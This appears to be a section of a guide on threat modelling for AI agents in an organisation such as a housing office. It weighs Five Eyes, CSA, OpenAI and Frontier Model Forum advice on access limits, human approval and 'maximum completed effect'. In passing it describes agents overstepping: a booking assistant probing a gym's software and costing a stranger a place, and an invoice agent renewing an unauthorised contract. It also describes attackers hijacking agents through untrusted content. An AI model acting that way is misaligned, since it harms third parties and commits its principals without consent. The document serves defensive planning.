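The Five Eyes agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because testing is still weak. If nobody can reliably validate an agent, it is safer to choose tasks where the organisation can tolerate a failure. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that organisations could cut back or drop some repetitive processes instead of automating them. A small office with no security staff can follow this advice without calculating anything.

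The waiting-list incident shows a weakness in judging risk by the task. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, yet a stranger lost a place. The agencies also tell organisations never to grant broad access, which could answer this objection, but their rule would still exclude almost any agent that reads a public inbox. OpenAI warns that overly restrictive controls can push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, a clerk who pastes case records into a private chatbot account would be worse protected than one using a limited official agent.

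CSA's approach of matching controls to capabilities would let the housing office concentrate on the few actions that could cause serious harm. In the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), companies welcomed the draft's risk-based approach and voluntary status but asked how an organisation can tell whether human oversight is "adequate", especially for irreversible decisions and at the speed agents work.

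Without a fixed standard, an owner who wants to run an agent may be tempted to adjust the scores until it passes. Owners can also assess only the capabilities they know about, and few would have listed finding flaws in a gym's software among a booking assistant's capabilities. Supporters can answer that no single standard would suit both a newsletter sorter and a payment agent. They can also argue that written reasons let others challenge a doubtful score, but this works only if someone independent reads them.

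AI companies and the Frontier Model Forum support wider use of agents within limits that software enforces outside the model. OpenAI proposes assessing an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. An organisation can estimate this without relying on a measured attack success rate by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model. The Forum warns that combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication is especially dangerous, and describes a proposal to deny agents at least one of the three. The housing agent has all three, but it can write only to the address on file, which greatly restricts its outside communication.

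These companies profit from wider use, but that does not make a well-placed limit less effective. The more serious objection is that a limit may not capture what the organisation intended. OpenAI's own guide describes an invoice agent that finds a subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the organisation to a contract. OpenAI would require independent approval for the renewal, but the experiments show how easily a person can miss a problem. Approval also comes too late for some harms, since checking a draft before it goes out cannot undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record.

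The maximum completed effect is probably the most useful test for the housing office. At stage 3, an attacker who controlled the model could send misleading replies and change contact preferences until the agent reached its daily limit of, say, 150 emails. Staff could use the log to find and correct these replies and changes, but a resident might already have missed a deadline. The head of housing could reasonably accept this risk if the software allowed only standard sentences that never state a deadline or refuse an application. By the same test, the agent should not be allowed to withdraw applications without approval. If the office cannot enforce these limits, it should follow the Five Eyes advice and keep the agent away from case records.

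### When a threat model is unfinished or out of date

Several signs suggest that a threat model is not ready for approval:

- Every threat has an attacker, or every harm falls on the organisation and none on people outside it.
- It lists human approval as a control but does not give the approver's name, the number of prompts a day or the share of false requests that the approver catches.
- The evidence is a vendor's assurance, or a test result with no date, model version or number of distinct scenarios.
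- Nobody has tried to stop the agent in the middle of a task.
- The person who accepted the residual risk has no authority to switch the agent off.

A finished threat model should also list the events that reopen it, such as a new tool, data source or permission. OpenAI also lists updates that give a read-only connection write access. The office should reopen the threat model, too, when an owner leaves, the agent takes on a new kind of work or the number of emails rises sharply. If the office received 10,000 emails a month instead of 2,000, its caseworkers would have 300 approvals to make instead of 60.

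A vendor can weaken a control without changing the model. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans used Anthropic's automated check by default instead of asking a person about each action. Customers who had pinned another default kept it. An organisation whose threat model relied on a person approving each action would have needed to pin that setting or assess the automated check.

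Incidents elsewhere and near misses matter too. After reading about the waiting list, the housing office should check who can cancel a viewing on its own website. A rise in refused tool calls may mean someone is testing the agent's limits. If caseworkers start approving requests in ten seconds instead of five minutes, the office should reopen the entry for human approval even if nothing has gone wrong.
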